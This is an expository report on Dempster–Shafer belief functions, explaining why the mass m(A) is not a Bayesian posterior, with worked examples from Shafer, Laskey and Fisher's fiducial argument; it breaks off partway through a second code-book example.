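# Dempster-Shafer belief functions and Bayesian probability: can the basic probability assignment be read as a posterior?

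## Mass, belief and posterior probability defined

Dempster–Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical theory of evidence. Like Bayesian probability, it expresses uncertainty in numbers between 0 and 1. A Bayesian spreads probability over single hypotheses, while a user of belief functions may also assign a portion of belief to a set of hypotheses without saying how it divides among the members. The basic probability assignment, m, records these portions, and m(A) is called the mass on A. Many readers take m(A) for an ordinary posterior probability, either the probability, given the evidence, that the truth lies in A or the probability that the evidence indicates A.

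The name "basic probability assignment" encourages people to read m as a posterior, and the values of m, like probabilities, lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) still uses "basic probability number" for m(A), and Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, write of allocating "a probability mass" to sets or intervals. Denœux's lecture slides, *Theory of belief functions*, describe m(A) as the probability of knowing only that the unknown value lies in A, given the available evidence. Bayesians also describe a posterior as a probability given the evidence. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory that is separate from probability theory, preferred the term "basic belief assignment", as in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000).

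The vocabulary comes from a series of articles on "upper and lower probabilities" that Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, published in the 1960s. They grew out of an argument of R. A. Fisher's, which was meant to derive probabilities for an unknown parameter from the data alone, without a prior distribution. Glenn Shafer studied the articles as a doctoral student and became more interested in their calculus of belief than in the statistics. His book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) presented that calculus as a general theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls wanting to surrender the word "probability" to the objective concept and build a subjective theory around the word "belief". Dempster's lower probabilities therefore became degrees of belief, although the term "basic probability" remained in use. According to Liu and Yager, in *Classic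 Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, the older terms had caused some confusion. Smets traces the joint name "Dempster–Shafer" to a 1984 work by Gordon and Shortliffe and thinks it misleading, because it covers several models in which belief functions have different meanings.

### Prior and posterior

Both theories begin with a frame of discernment, Θ, which is a set of mutually exclusive hypotheses, one of which is true. Each subset A of Θ represents the proposition that the true hypothesis is in A. Smaller subsets represent more specific propositions. A subset with one member specifies which hypothesis is true, while Θ adds no information because the true hypothesis is already assumed to be in it.

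Shafer (1978), in *Two Theories of Probability*, describes the Bayesian theory as the view that one assesses evidence by conditioning additive probability distributions, and dates it to the work of Bayes and Laplace in the later eighteenth century. In detail it goes like this. Before looking at the evidence E, the Bayesian gives each hypothesis θ a prior probability p(θ), and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of a set is the sum over its members:

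P(A) = Σ p(θ), over all θ in A.

That equation is what "additive" means. The Bayesian also needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, P(E | θ), which is the probability of seeing E if θ is true. Bayes's rule then multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

p(θ | E) = p(θ) P(E | θ) / Σ p(θ′) P(E | θ′), where the sum runs over all θ′ in Θ.

The result is the posterior probability of θ, and the posterior probability of a set is again the sum over its members.

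A posterior requires a prior, and changing the prior generally changes the posterior. For example, suppose the elements of Θ = {a, b, c} have priors 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the evidence has probability 0.2 under a, 1 under b and 0.6 under c. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of the evidence gives 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15, which sum to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the posterior probability that the truth lies in {a, b} is 0.7. With equal priors, the same evidence would give posteriors of 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9.

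### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every subset of Θ. The empty set must get 0, and the masses of all the subsets must sum to 1. Smets drops the condition on the empty set for reasons to do with conflicting evidence. A set with mass above zero is called a focal set. In Smets's account, m(A) is the part of someone's belief that supports A but, for lack of information, does not support any more specific subset.

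Two further functions come from m by addition. The belief in A adds up every mass that sits inside A, and the plausibility of A adds up every mass that touches A at all:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B contained in A.

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that overlap A.

Every focal set either overlaps A or lies inside not-A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A). Belief never exceeds plausibility, since a focal set inside A also overlaps A.

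The table below shows a mass function on three hypotheses from Denœux (2016), *Representation of evidence*, with the belief and plausibility calculated from it. The last column gives the posterior probabilities from the worked example for comparison. These posteriors describe a different state of opinion from the mass function, and only how the figures change from one set of hypotheses to another matters here.

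| Set A | m(A) | Bel(A) | Pl(A) | Posterior P(A given E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| {b} | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| {c} | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| {a, b} | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| {a, c} | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| {b, c} | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Θ = {a, b, c} | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The belief in {a, b}, for instance, is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in {c}, or 0.85. The gap of 0.50 between them is mass on sets that overlap {a, b} but also contain c: 0.30 on {a, c}, 0.10 on {b, c} and 0.10 on Θ. (Dempster's older terms "lower" and "upper" probability suggest that a posterior must fall somewhere in that gap, which is a separate claim.)

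Belief in a proposition and belief in its negation need not sum to 1. Liu and Yager illustrate this with an example from Jakob Bernoulli. Someone stabs a man in a crowd, and Gracchus turns pale under questioning. His pallor proves guilt if it comes from a guilty conscience, but proves nothing if it comes from fear, cold, anger or love. The pallor therefore justifies some belief in guilt and none in innocence, and the remaining mass goes to the frame {guilty, innocent} as a whole. A probability distribution would have to assign that remainder to innocence.

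One can also go back from belief to mass by subtraction. For a set of two hypotheses the formula is

m({a, b}) = Bel({a, b}) − Bel({a}) − Bel({b}),

which in the table gives 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.20. For larger sets the formula continues with alternating signs, as in the inclusion–exclusion rule for counting. The mass on {a, b} is therefore a residue: the belief in the pair that does not already belong to one member or the other. If belief were additive, the residue would be zero for every set with more than one member.

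### Why mass is not the probability that the truth lies in A

P(A) is the sum of p(θ) over the elements θ of A, and Bel(A) is the sum of m(B) over the subsets B of A. The counterpart of m is therefore p, since both give the individual terms being summed, and the counterpart of Bel is P. Reading m(A) as the probability that the truth lies in A confuses one of these terms with the total. Much of the confusion comes from notation, because P(A) and m(A) are both written with a set in the brackets and so look like competing values for the same quantity.

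The frame Θ lists all the possibilities, so the truth lies in Θ with probability 1 both before and after any evidence, yet m(Θ) is 0.1 in the table. In an example from Laskey (1987), *Belief in Belief Functions*, a spy reports on whether the enemy will attack at dawn. The analysis puts mass 2/3 on {no} and 1/3 on the frame {yes, no}, although the enemy is certain either to attack or not to attack. Denœux interprets the mass on the whole frame as the probability of knowing nothing, which may well be 1/3.

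Probability also never falls when a set grows. Everything that makes {a, c} true also makes Θ = {a, b, c} true, so Θ is at least as probable. Yet the mass drops from 0.30 for {a, c} to 0.10 for Θ. A set can also have more mass than its members combined. Smets describes a murder inquiry in which a witness of reliability 0.7 says that the killer was a man, and the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The pair {Phil, Tom} gets mass 0.7, and neither man gets any mass alone. If these masses were probabilities, Phil and Tom would each have probability 0, so the probability that one of them was the killer would also be 0, rather than 0.7.

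The masses in the table sum to 1, as the definition requires, while the posterior probabilities in the last column sum to 4. In general, on a frame of n hypotheses, each hypothesis θ belongs to exactly half of the 2ⁿ subsets, so summing P(A) over all subsets counts each p(θ) 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. Since the p(θ) sum to 1, the total is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 1 only when n = 1.

On a frame Θ of two or more hypotheses, no mass function m can equal the probability P(A) for every subset A. If the two agreed everywhere, m(Θ) would equal P(Θ) = 1. Since masses sum to 1, every single hypothesis would then have mass 0 and hence probability 0, but the probabilities of the single hypotheses must sum to 1. The proof holds however P was obtained, so no choice of prior can make m(A) equal the posterior probability of every A.

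Mass and probability can agree on single hypotheses if the belief function is additive, meaning that its focal sets are all single hypotheses. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, points out that every Bayesian distribution is a belief function of this kind, with m({θ}) = p(θ) and mass 0 on every larger set. Then Bel(A) = Pl(A) = P(A) for every A. The posterior in the table gives masses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on {a}, {b} and {c}. Mass and probability still differ on every larger set with nonzero probability. For example, m({a, b}) is 0 while P({a, b}) is 0.7. Conversely, if m({θ}) = p(θ) for every θ, the belief function must be additive, because the single hypotheses account for all the mass.

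Specialists call the additive case "Bayesian", as Pichon (2025) does in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*. This label can also mislead. A mass function that assigns mass only to single hypotheses has the form of a probability distribution, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it was derived from a prior by Bayes's rule, or that it matches what Bayes's rule would give for the same evidence.

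Adding the phrase "and nothing more specific", which appears in most explanations of mass, does not make the simple reading correct. Under the amended reading, m(A) would be the probability that the truth lies in A and in no smaller set. But the truth is a single hypothesis, so if it lies in {a, b}, it also lies in {a} or in {b}. The amended proposition is therefore false for any set of two or more hypotheses, and its probability is zero. The phrase makes sense only for something that can be vague, such as a report, a piece of evidence or a state of knowledge. For example, a witness can tell the police that the killer was Phil or Tom without saying which, even though the killer was only one of them.

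*Bridging belief function theory to modern machine learning* (2015) makes a related distinction between interpretations of m. Some treat a mass function as a generalised discrete probability whose values are known only to within an interval. Others treat it as a set description of an unknown value, with weights that sum to one. On the set-based view, the weights belong to the descriptions, and several descriptions can be true of the same fact.

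### The truth, the message and the code

Shafer's own account of mass rests on a standard of comparison in which a sender puts a true statement of the form "the truth is in A" into a code picked at random with known chances, and the receiver sees only the encoded text. For any set A, that story contains three propositions which are easy to run together:

- The truth lies in A.
- The message was A, meaning that A is the set the sender put into code.
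- The code used was one that decodes the received text to A.

In Laskey's spy case, take A to be {no}. The proposition that the truth lies in {no} is about the enemy, and means that there will be no attack. The proposition that the message was {no} is about the spy, and means that the spy found out there would be no attack and reported it. The proposition about the code concerns the random draw. One code, with chance 2/3, turns the received text into {no}. The other, with chance 1/3, turns it into the whole frame, meaning that the spy could not tell. If the spy could not tell, the enemy may still stay in camp, in which case the truth lies in {no} although the message was not {no} and the code was not the one that yields {no}. But if the message was {no}, there is no attack, because the spy's messages are true.

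The proposition about the message is the plausible candidate for a Bayesian reading of m, because it passes every test that the proposition about the truth fails. The sender encodes exactly one set, so the probabilities of the possible messages sum to 1, as masses do. "The message was {no}" does not imply "the message was {yes, no}", so the larger set need not have the larger probability. A probability of 1/3 that the message was the whole frame also makes sense, because it is the probability that the spy had nothing to report.

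Shafer comes close to endorsing this reading when he describes m(A) as the total chance, "in a certain sense", that A was the true message. He qualifies this in a footnote, saying that no random mechanism produces the message A with chance m(A) and that the number is only the sum of the chances of the codes that decode the text to A. Later textbook explanations tend to repeat the description without the footnote. Denœux, for example, describes m(A) as the chance that the original message was A, though he adds that nobody assumes the true answer itself was picked at random.

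The story gives chances for the codes but none for the messages. Once the text has arrived, each code turns it into a single set, so the message was A exactly when the code was one of those that yield A. In a footnote, Shafer proposes that the receiver keep the original chances of the codes after seeing the text, and so believe to degree m(A) that the message was A. Laskey expects readers to take that number for the Bayesian probability of the message, and argues that in general this is a mistake. A Bayesian would first ask how likely each message was before the text arrived. If spies seldom learn anything definite, a text that reads "no attack" in one code and "cannot tell" in the other is some evidence for the code that yields "cannot tell".

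## How chances about the evidence produce a mass function

Every mass in the coded-message example is a sum of chances, and the chances belong to the codes. The same construction covers witnesses, instruments and statistical samples. It starts from a set Ω of possible states of the evidence, for instance the codes that the sender might have used, or the states "reliable" and "unreliable" of a witness. Each state ω has a known chance P(ω), and these chances sum to 1. A rule Γ links the states to the frame: Γ(ω) is the set of hypotheses in Θ that remain possible if ω is the actual state. The mass on a set A is then the total chance of the states that leave exactly A open:

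m(A) = Σ P(ω), over all ω in Ω with Γ(ω) = A.

The mass of a set is the total chance of the states ω for which Γ(ω) equals that set. Each state yields exactly one set, so the masses sum to 1, as the chances do. If a state leaves no hypothesis open, one has to discard it and rescale the rest, but the examples below contain no such state. Bel(A) is the total chance of the states for which Γ(ω) lies inside A, and Pl(A) is the total chance of those for which Γ(ω) overlaps A.

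Dempster called Γ a multivalued mapping in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), which Liu and Yager reprint. An ordinary function would assign one hypothesis to each state, so the chances on Ω would give a probability distribution on Θ. Since Γ may assign several hypotheses to one state, nothing determines how the chance of that state divides among them. Dempster therefore took Bel(A) as the least probability that A can receive from Ω, and Pl(A) as the most it can receive.

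### A witness and a spy

The simplest case has a single witness. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, imagines that Betty tells him a tree fell on his car. All he knows about Betty is that she comes from a class of witnesses who are reliable 90% of the time. So Ω = {reliable, unreliable}, with chances 0.9 and 0.1, and Θ = {fell, did not fall}. If Betty is reliable, the tree fell, and Γ(reliable) = {fell}. If she is unreliable, her statement is worthless as evidence and the tree may or may not have fallen, so Γ(unreliable) = Θ. The masses are

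m({fell}) = 0.9 and m(Θ) = 0.1.

The belief that the tree fell is 0.9, and the plausibility is 1. The belief that it did not fall is 0, and the plausibility is 0.1.

An unreliable Betty may still happen to be right, so Γ(unreliable) is Θ. Suppose the chances stayed the same but the other 10% of witnesses always stated the opposite of the truth. Then Γ(unreliable) would be {did not fall}, and the mass of 0.1 would move from Θ to that hypothesis, making the belief function additive.

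A lie can also leave the whole frame open, depending on the question. Shafer borrows an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician J. H. Lambert. All α's are β's, and a randomizing device that tells the truth with chance s, and otherwise lies, reports that γ is an α. If the report is true, γ is a β. If it is a lie, γ is not an α but might still be a β. On the question of whether γ is a β, the report therefore gives mass s to "yes" and 1 − s to the whole frame, Θ. If the question were whether γ is an α, a lie would mean the answer is "no". Shafer calls a mass function with one portion on a single set and the rest on Θ a simple support function.

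The spy example works in the same way, with codes in place of degrees of reliability. The frame is {yes, no}, for whether the enemy will attack at dawn. In Laskey's version the spy sends one of three words, and which word she sends depends both on what she found out and on the code:

| What the spy found out | Word in code ω₁ (chance 1/3) | Word in code ω₂ (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| {yes}: there will be an attack | APPLE | APPLE |
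| {no}: there will be no attack | CHERRY | BANANA |
| {yes, no}: she could not tell | BANANA | CHERRY |

The word BANANA arrives. In code ω₁ it stands for {yes, no}, and in code ω₂ it stands for {no}. So Γ(ω₁) = Θ and Γ(ω₂) = {no}, which gives

m({no}) = 2/3 and m(Θ) = 1/3.

If CHERRY had arrived, the two masses would have been swapped. If APPLE had arrived, both codes would have yielded {yes}, so {yes} would have had mass 1. The codes have the same chances in all three cases, but the word received determines Γ.

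With enough codes, the story can produce any mass function. Seven codes would reproduce the earlier table for {a, b, c} if each code decoded the received text to a different set in the table and had a chance equal to that set's mass. Shafer needs this generality because he wants an example to match any item of evidence, including an apparent erasure or a burst of static, which might mean any of several things with different probabilities.

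### The chance that the message was A

In the spy example, the code is random, but nothing in the story makes the spy's finding random. This is why Shafer had to describe m(A) as the chance of a particular message only "in a certain sense".

Suppose she has found out that there will be no attack, and she encodes this finding many times, drawing a new code at random each time. The message is always {no}. BANANA comes up two-thirds of the time, and whenever it does, the receiver gives {no} a mass of 2/3. If she instead could not tell whether there would be an attack, BANANA would come up one-third of the time, and the receiver would still give {no} a mass of 2/3 each time, even though the message is never {no}.

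In both series, however, code ω₂ is used for 2/3 of all the words that arrive. So m(A) is the chance of a set of codes, C. Once the text arrives, C can also be described as the set of codes that decode the text to A. Shafer's proposal to keep the original chances depends on this second description, which turns a belief that the code belongs to C into a belief that the message was A.

There is a wrinkle, which is that nobody can pick out C by that description until the text has arrived. Beforehand the receiver can only have a degree of belief about each code by name. It takes the word BANANA to make ω₂ the code that yields {no}. Written out for the spy, the reasoning goes like this:

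1. Before any word arrives, the chance that the spy is using ω₂ is 2/3.
2. BANANA arrives.
3. Given BANANA, the spy used ω₂ exactly when her message was {no}.
4. The receiver still believes to degree 2/3 that she used ω₂.
5. The receiver therefore believes to degree 2/3 that the message was {no} and, since her messages are true, that there will be no attack.

The first two lines are assumptions in the story, the third comes from the code book, and the fifth follows from the others. Only the fourth line needs a further judgement. It isn't enough that the code is independent of the message, because the word received depends on both, and a Bayesian would use that word to revise the probabilities of both.

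### Keeping the chances after the evidence

In 1981 Shafer defended the fourth line mainly as natural. He compared it to what non-Bayesian statisticians do when they draw a random sample and keep using the chances of the draw after seeing the sample. He granted that someone could refuse, and could instead model the true message as an unknown parameter and the encoded text as the observation. He thought such a model would not be very useful without other evidence about the message.

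Shafer later turned the appeal to naturalness into an explicit condition in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2010). He reads a probability as a claim that no strategy of betting against it will multiply the money at risk by a large factor. Passing from chances on Ω to beliefs on Θ requires that this claim hold for the chances and that Γ be correct, meaning that the truth lies in Γ(ω) when ω is the actual state. It also requires what Shafer calls a judgement of irrelevance, which is that learning Γ does not help a person betting against the chances on Ω.

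For Betty, the judgement is that hearing what she said does not help anyone bet on whether she is reliable. That seems reasonable for an ordinary remark about the weather, but it would be wrong if unreliable witnesses were especially likely to report falling trees. Shafer concedes that it is easy to construct cases in which the judgements of irrelevance behind Dempster's rule, the theory's rule for combining evidence, are "unreasonable or clearly wrong". He also points out that Bayesians need a judgement of the same kind, since conditioning on an event is appropriate only if that event is the only relevant thing one has learned.

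In his reply to his critics, Shafer shows where this judgement enters the arithmetic. He sets up a full probability model covering Betty's reliability, her testimony and the tree. Conditioning on what she said gives a new probability, Q(reliable). The construction then runs as before, except that the mass on {fell} is Q(reliable) instead of the original 0.9, with the rest on Θ. Shafer keeps the 0.9 because he has a frequency for the reliability of witnesses like Betty, but none for trees landing on his car or for people telling him so. He holds that where there is no evidence for a probability, the probability does not exist and one should not make it up.

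That answer explains why he regards the original chance as the better-founded number, even though it leaves out something the listener now knows. The answer will not satisfy someone who thinks a rough guess about trees is better than none.

### Fisher's fiducial argument and Dempster's use of it

The practice of keeping the chances is older than belief functions and comes from the fiducial argument, which R. A. Fisher first illustrated in 1930 and was still defending in 1956. Suppose an instrument's reading x is the true value θ plus an error ω, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before the reading, ω has a 95% chance of lying between −1.96 and 1.96. If the instrument then reads 10, the true value must be 10 − ω. If one keeps the original distribution for ω, θ has a 95% probability of lying between 8.04 and 11.96.

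Here Γ(ω) = {10 − ω}. Each error leaves a single hypothesis open, so the result is an ordinary probability distribution for θ, obtained without a prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer*, called the fiducial argument a means of "obtaining something from nothing". Most statisticians were also uncomfortable with it and, Shafer recalls, found Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals more persuasive. He quotes a 1961 summary of the complaints, including that the argument could give more than one answer to the same problem.

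Dempster joined the controversy in the early 1960s, first by giving further examples of inconsistency. He then took up data that come in separate categories, where Fisher's argument, as Fisher had stated it, did not apply. In a coin toss, for example, let θ be the coin's chance of landing heads, and let ω be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin lands heads whenever ω is no greater than θ. Suppose that θ must be 0.2, 0.5 or 1 (a two-headed coin), and that the coin lands heads.

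| Range of ω | Coins that would have landed heads, Γ(ω) | Chance, and so mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | {0.2, 0.5, 1} | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | {0.5, 1} | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | {1} | 0.5 |

Many values of ω now leave more than one hypothesis open, so the fiducial argument yields a mass function instead of a probability distribution. Surprisingly, a single head puts mass 0.5 on the two-headed coin, because half of the possible draws would have produced heads with that coin only. Anyone who knows that two-headed coins are rare will think this figure far too high, and must add that knowledge as further evidence.

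Dempster set out his method in *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data* (1966). The method starts with a probability measure over the samples that might be drawn, removes those that the observations show were impossible, and keeps the measure on the rest. For the normal error model, it gives Fisher's answer. Dempster warned against treating the measure as a disguised Bayesian prior. He argued that it expresses the assumption that all samples are equally likely, a kind of assumption that statisticians usually regard as objective.

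As the title suggests, he wanted posterior probabilities. He intended a statement that θ exceeds 5.1 with probability 0.035 to convey the same sort of information as the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn with 35 white balls and 965 black ones. His method usually supplied a pair of bounds instead of a single number. *Dempster–Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* (2010) still uses the word "posterior", but for a distribution over subsets of the parameter space rather than over the parameter itself.

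Dempster himself stressed the connection with Fisher in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* (2010), and the survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) still treats his approach under the heading of fiducial inference. In *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024), Lawrence and colleagues use Dempster's phrase "continuing to believe" for the step of keeping the original distribution of ω even though ω already has a definite, unseen value.

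For a single observation that falls into one of K categories, ω can consist of K − 1 numbers or just one. Lawrence and colleagues find that keeping the distribution of all K − 1 numbers has some unappealing consequences, and they propose a method that keeps the distribution of one. The instruction to "keep the chances" is therefore incomplete until someone has chosen Ω. Shafer's code story settles the choice because it includes the codes and their chances. In his later account of it, Shafer writes that the receiver goes on believing those chances "in the fiducial spirit".

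### Belief in portions

Shafer's first version of the theory, in his 1973 dissertation *Allocations of Probability*, starts from belief as a quantity that a person can distribute, and does not use codes. He drew the idea from older writers, among them the logician William Donkin, who wrote of distributing belief over hypotheses, and Jacob Bernoulli, for whom probability differed from certainty as a part differs from the whole. If belief comes in parts, a person might commit some portions to individual hypotheses and others only to groups of them. Each portion goes to the most specific proposition it supports, and m(A) is the size of the portion that goes to A.

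On this account, one divides Shafer's belief about the car into a portion of 0.9 that supports "fell" and a portion of 0.1 that supports only the frame as a whole. The mathematics is the same as before. Shafer proved that a mapping from a structure of ordinary probabilities can represent any belief function, and this mapping plays the role of Γ. But the portions don't have to be chances of anything, and m(A) is not the probability of any message. The dissertation treats m(A) as an amount of belief, not a probability, so it doesn't answer the question "the probability of what, given the evidence?"

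It also gives little help with choosing the numbers. During Shafer's year at Stanford in 1978–79, David Krantz and Amos Tversky, two experts on psychological measurement, pressed him to say what scale the theory uses if it measures the strength of evidence. For simple support functions, he could point to witnesses with different chances of being reliable, which the English bishop George Hooper had analysed in the seventeenth century. The randomly coded message extended the scale to all belief functions.

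### Chance in the truth and chance in the evidence

Shafer thinks that Bayesians also use a scale of examples, but of a different kind. In a Bayesian example, chance generates the truth, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of known composition. Saying that A has probability 0.9 means that one's evidence supports A about as strongly as knowing that a chance process produces A nine times in ten. In an example for belief functions, chance governs the meaning of the evidence, and the truth need not be random. Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, describe the two approaches as languages, each with its own examples of how to use its numbers.

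If Shafer's evidence about the car were like knowing that a machine drops trees on cars in 90% of cases, he would give "did not fall" a probability of 0.1, because he would know that no tree falls in the other 10%. Knowing that 90% of witnesses are reliable gives him no information about what happens to cars when a witness is unreliable, so he has no reason to assign the leftover 0.1 to "did not fall". The 90% frequency therefore supports a simple support function for the witness, rather than the probability distribution it would support for the machine.

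The examples in both theories need not be realistic. People seldom receive randomly coded messages or know the chances by which nature produced the facts, so they look for the example that most closely matches their evidence. Whether this is a good enough foundation is disputed. Shafer defends his own examples on the practical ground that people often know more about how far to trust the evidence than about the process that produced the truth.

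### Transitory and permanent compatibility relations

Even if everyone accepts the frequency of 0.9, it is a frequency on Ω and may not be a frequency of anything in Θ. Betty's statement created the compatibility relation between her reliability and the tree, which Γ expresses. Shafer calls this relation transitory because it holds only on this occasion. The other witnesses in the class that supplied the 90% were talking about other matters. Shafer asks whether listening to such witnesses through life will prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on his car. It won't, because they will not keep telling him that one did.

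The coded message is also transitory. Whoever supplies the message may choose a different one each time the story repeats, and the received text then gives a different relation between codes and hypotheses.

A permanent relation holds in every repetition. The simplest case is a known frequency adopted directly as a belief function. Here Ω and Θ are the same set, Γ(ω) = {ω}, and belief equals probability. A permanent relation can also leave some mass on larger sets, if the random draw only partly determines the truth. Suppose a machine drops a tree on the car with chance 0.9, and otherwise leaves the decision to a gardener whose habits nobody knows. This gives mass 0.9 to {fell} and 0.1 to Θ, exactly as Betty's testimony did. But over many repetitions of the machine, a tree will hit the car at least about 90% of the time. Betty's testimony has no corresponding series of repetitions, so her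 0.9 doesn't bound any frequency of fallen trees.

A reader can't tell from the masses alone which kind of relation produced them, even when they look like an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose a text decodes to {yes} in a code with chance 1/3 and to {no} in a code with chance 2/3. The belief function is then additive, with 1/3 on an attack and 2/3 on no attack. These figures are the chances of the two codes, and the calculation used no information about how often the enemy attacks. A reader who saw only the figures could easily suppose that the enemy attacks on one morning in three.

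## The Bayesian posterior for the same coded message

A Bayesian who receives the word BANANA can use the same information as Shafer's receiver, the code book and the chances of the codes, but also needs a prior probability for each message, which Shafer's story leaves out. With these priors, Bayes's rule gives a posterior probability that the message was A, which we can compare with m(A).

### A prior over the messages

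Write π(A) for the prior probability that the sender's message is A. The choice of code has nothing to do with the message, so the probability that the sender has message A and uses code ω is π(A)P(ω). Each such pair produces one definite word. When the word w arrives, the Bayesian discards every pair that would have produced a different word and rescales the rest. The posterior probability of A is therefore proportional to

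π(A) × Σ P(ω), over all codes ω that turn A into w.

Now suppose, as Shafer does, that each code decodes w to exactly one message. Then a code turns A into w exactly when Γ(ω) = A, and the sum above is the mass m(A). So

π(A | w) = π(A) m(A) / Σ π(B) m(B), where the sum runs over all the focal sets B.

This equals m(A) at every focal set only if π(A) equals the denominator at every focal set, so all the focal sets must have the same prior probability. Conversely, if they do, the prior cancels and leaves m(A). The priors of the other messages don't matter, because no code could have turned those messages into w. If only one message could have produced the word, as with APPLE, the mass and the posterior are both 1 whatever the prior.

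Laskey credits this result to Peter Williams, who reviewed Shafer's 1976 book and took part in the published discussion of Shafer's *Belief functions and parametric models* in 1982. In her account, m(A) is the posterior probability of A if all messages were equally likely beforehand. This assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, since only the focal sets have to be equally likely.

As a worked example, suppose the mass function on {a, b, c} from the start of the report came from seven codes, one for each focal set. Suppose also that the sender is fairly well informed, so each message naming a single hypothesis has prior probability 0.2 and each of the other four has 0.1.

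| Message A | m(A) | Prior π(A) | π(A) × m(A) | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| {b} | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| {c} | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| {a, b} | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| {a, c} | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| {b, c} | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| Θ | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.08 |

The mass on {a, c} is twice the mass on {c}, but the two messages have the same posterior probability because the sender was half as likely to have {a, c} to send as {c}. The total mass on single hypotheses is 0.30, while the posterior probability that the message named a single hypothesis is 0.46.

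A receiver who wants m to be the posterior for every possible code book has to give all the messages equal prior probability, which amounts to a strong opinion about the sender. With ten hypotheses there are 1,023 possible messages, and only ten of them name a single hypothesis. The receiver would have to think, before hearing anything, that the sender has less than a 1% chance of knowing exactly which hypothesis is true.

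Later work seldom states the condition when describing m. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) describes the mass of a set as the probability that the original message meant that the answer lies in that set, and mentions no prior. *Local Differential Privacy for Belief Functions* (2022) keeps Shafer's qualifier "in a sense" when describing m(A) as the total chance of the message.

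### The spy's posterior

In the spy example, the message {no} becomes BANANA only in code ω₂, which has chance 2/3, and the message Θ becomes BANANA only in ω₁, which has chance 1/3. So the word is twice as likely if the message is {no} as if it is Θ. Laskey writes the prior odds of {no} against Θ as a : 1, and the posterior odds are then

2a : 1.

The prior probability of {yes} does not affect the posterior, because neither code turns {yes} into BANANA. When a = 1, the posterior odds are 2 : 1, and the posterior probability of {no} is 2/3, the same as its mass. If this spy usually finds out what the enemy is planning and the enemy usually stays put, so that a = 4, the posterior probability of {no} is 8/9. When a = 1/8, it is 0.2.

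That last case is worth following further, because it shows what happens to Shafer's step of keeping the chances of the codes. Suppose that the spy finds out about an attack 10% of the time, finds out that there will be no attack 10% of the time, and otherwise comes back with nothing. In 900 missions, the expected counts are:

| Word | Missions on which it arrives | Missions on which she used ω₂ | Share using ω₂ |
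|---|---|---|---|
| BANANA | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| CHERRY | 510 | 480 | 94% |
| APPLE | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| Any word | 900 | 600 | 67% |

A receiver who believes to degree 2/3 that the sender used ω₂, whatever word arrives, is right about the 900 missions as a whole. But the sender used ω₂ on only one in five of the missions on which BANANA arrives. Shafer would not accept the table as a description of his story, because in his later version the sender picks each message "arbitrarily", so neither the 10% nor the 20% is fixed.

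The table also connects equal priors with Shafer's judgement of irrelevance, that learning Γ does not help anyone bet against the chances of the codes. The probability of BANANA is π({no}) given ω₂ and π(Θ) given ω₁, because a spy using ω₂ sends it exactly when her message is {no}, and a spy using ω₁ exactly when her message is Θ. The word is evidence about the code exactly when these probabilities differ. If they are equal, a Bayesian will keep the chances of 2/3 and 1/3, as Shafer does. So whenever each code decodes the word to a different message, Williams's condition and Shafer's judgement are equivalent for anyone who has a prior over messages.

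Even with equal priors, 2/3 is the posterior probability that the message was {no}. The probability that there will be no attack also includes part of the remaining 1/3. If the enemy stays in camp on half the occasions when the spy could not tell, the probability of no attack is 2/3 + 1/6, or 5/6. To get that figure, the Bayesian must also supply the probability of an attack given that the spy could not tell.

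### A second code book with the same masses

So far the masses and the prior have been enough to work out the posterior of each message. Laskey's second example takes that away. The spy, her possible findings and the chances of the two codes stay as they were, and so does ω₂. But a cruder code, ω₁*, replaces ω₁. It distinguishes only between confirming an attack and not confirming one:

| What the spy found out | Word in code ω₁* (chance 1/3) | Word in code ω₂ (chance 2/3) |
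|---|---|---|
| {yes}: there will be an attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| {no}: there will be no attack | BANANA | BANANA |
| {yes, no}: she could not tell | BANANA | CHERRY |

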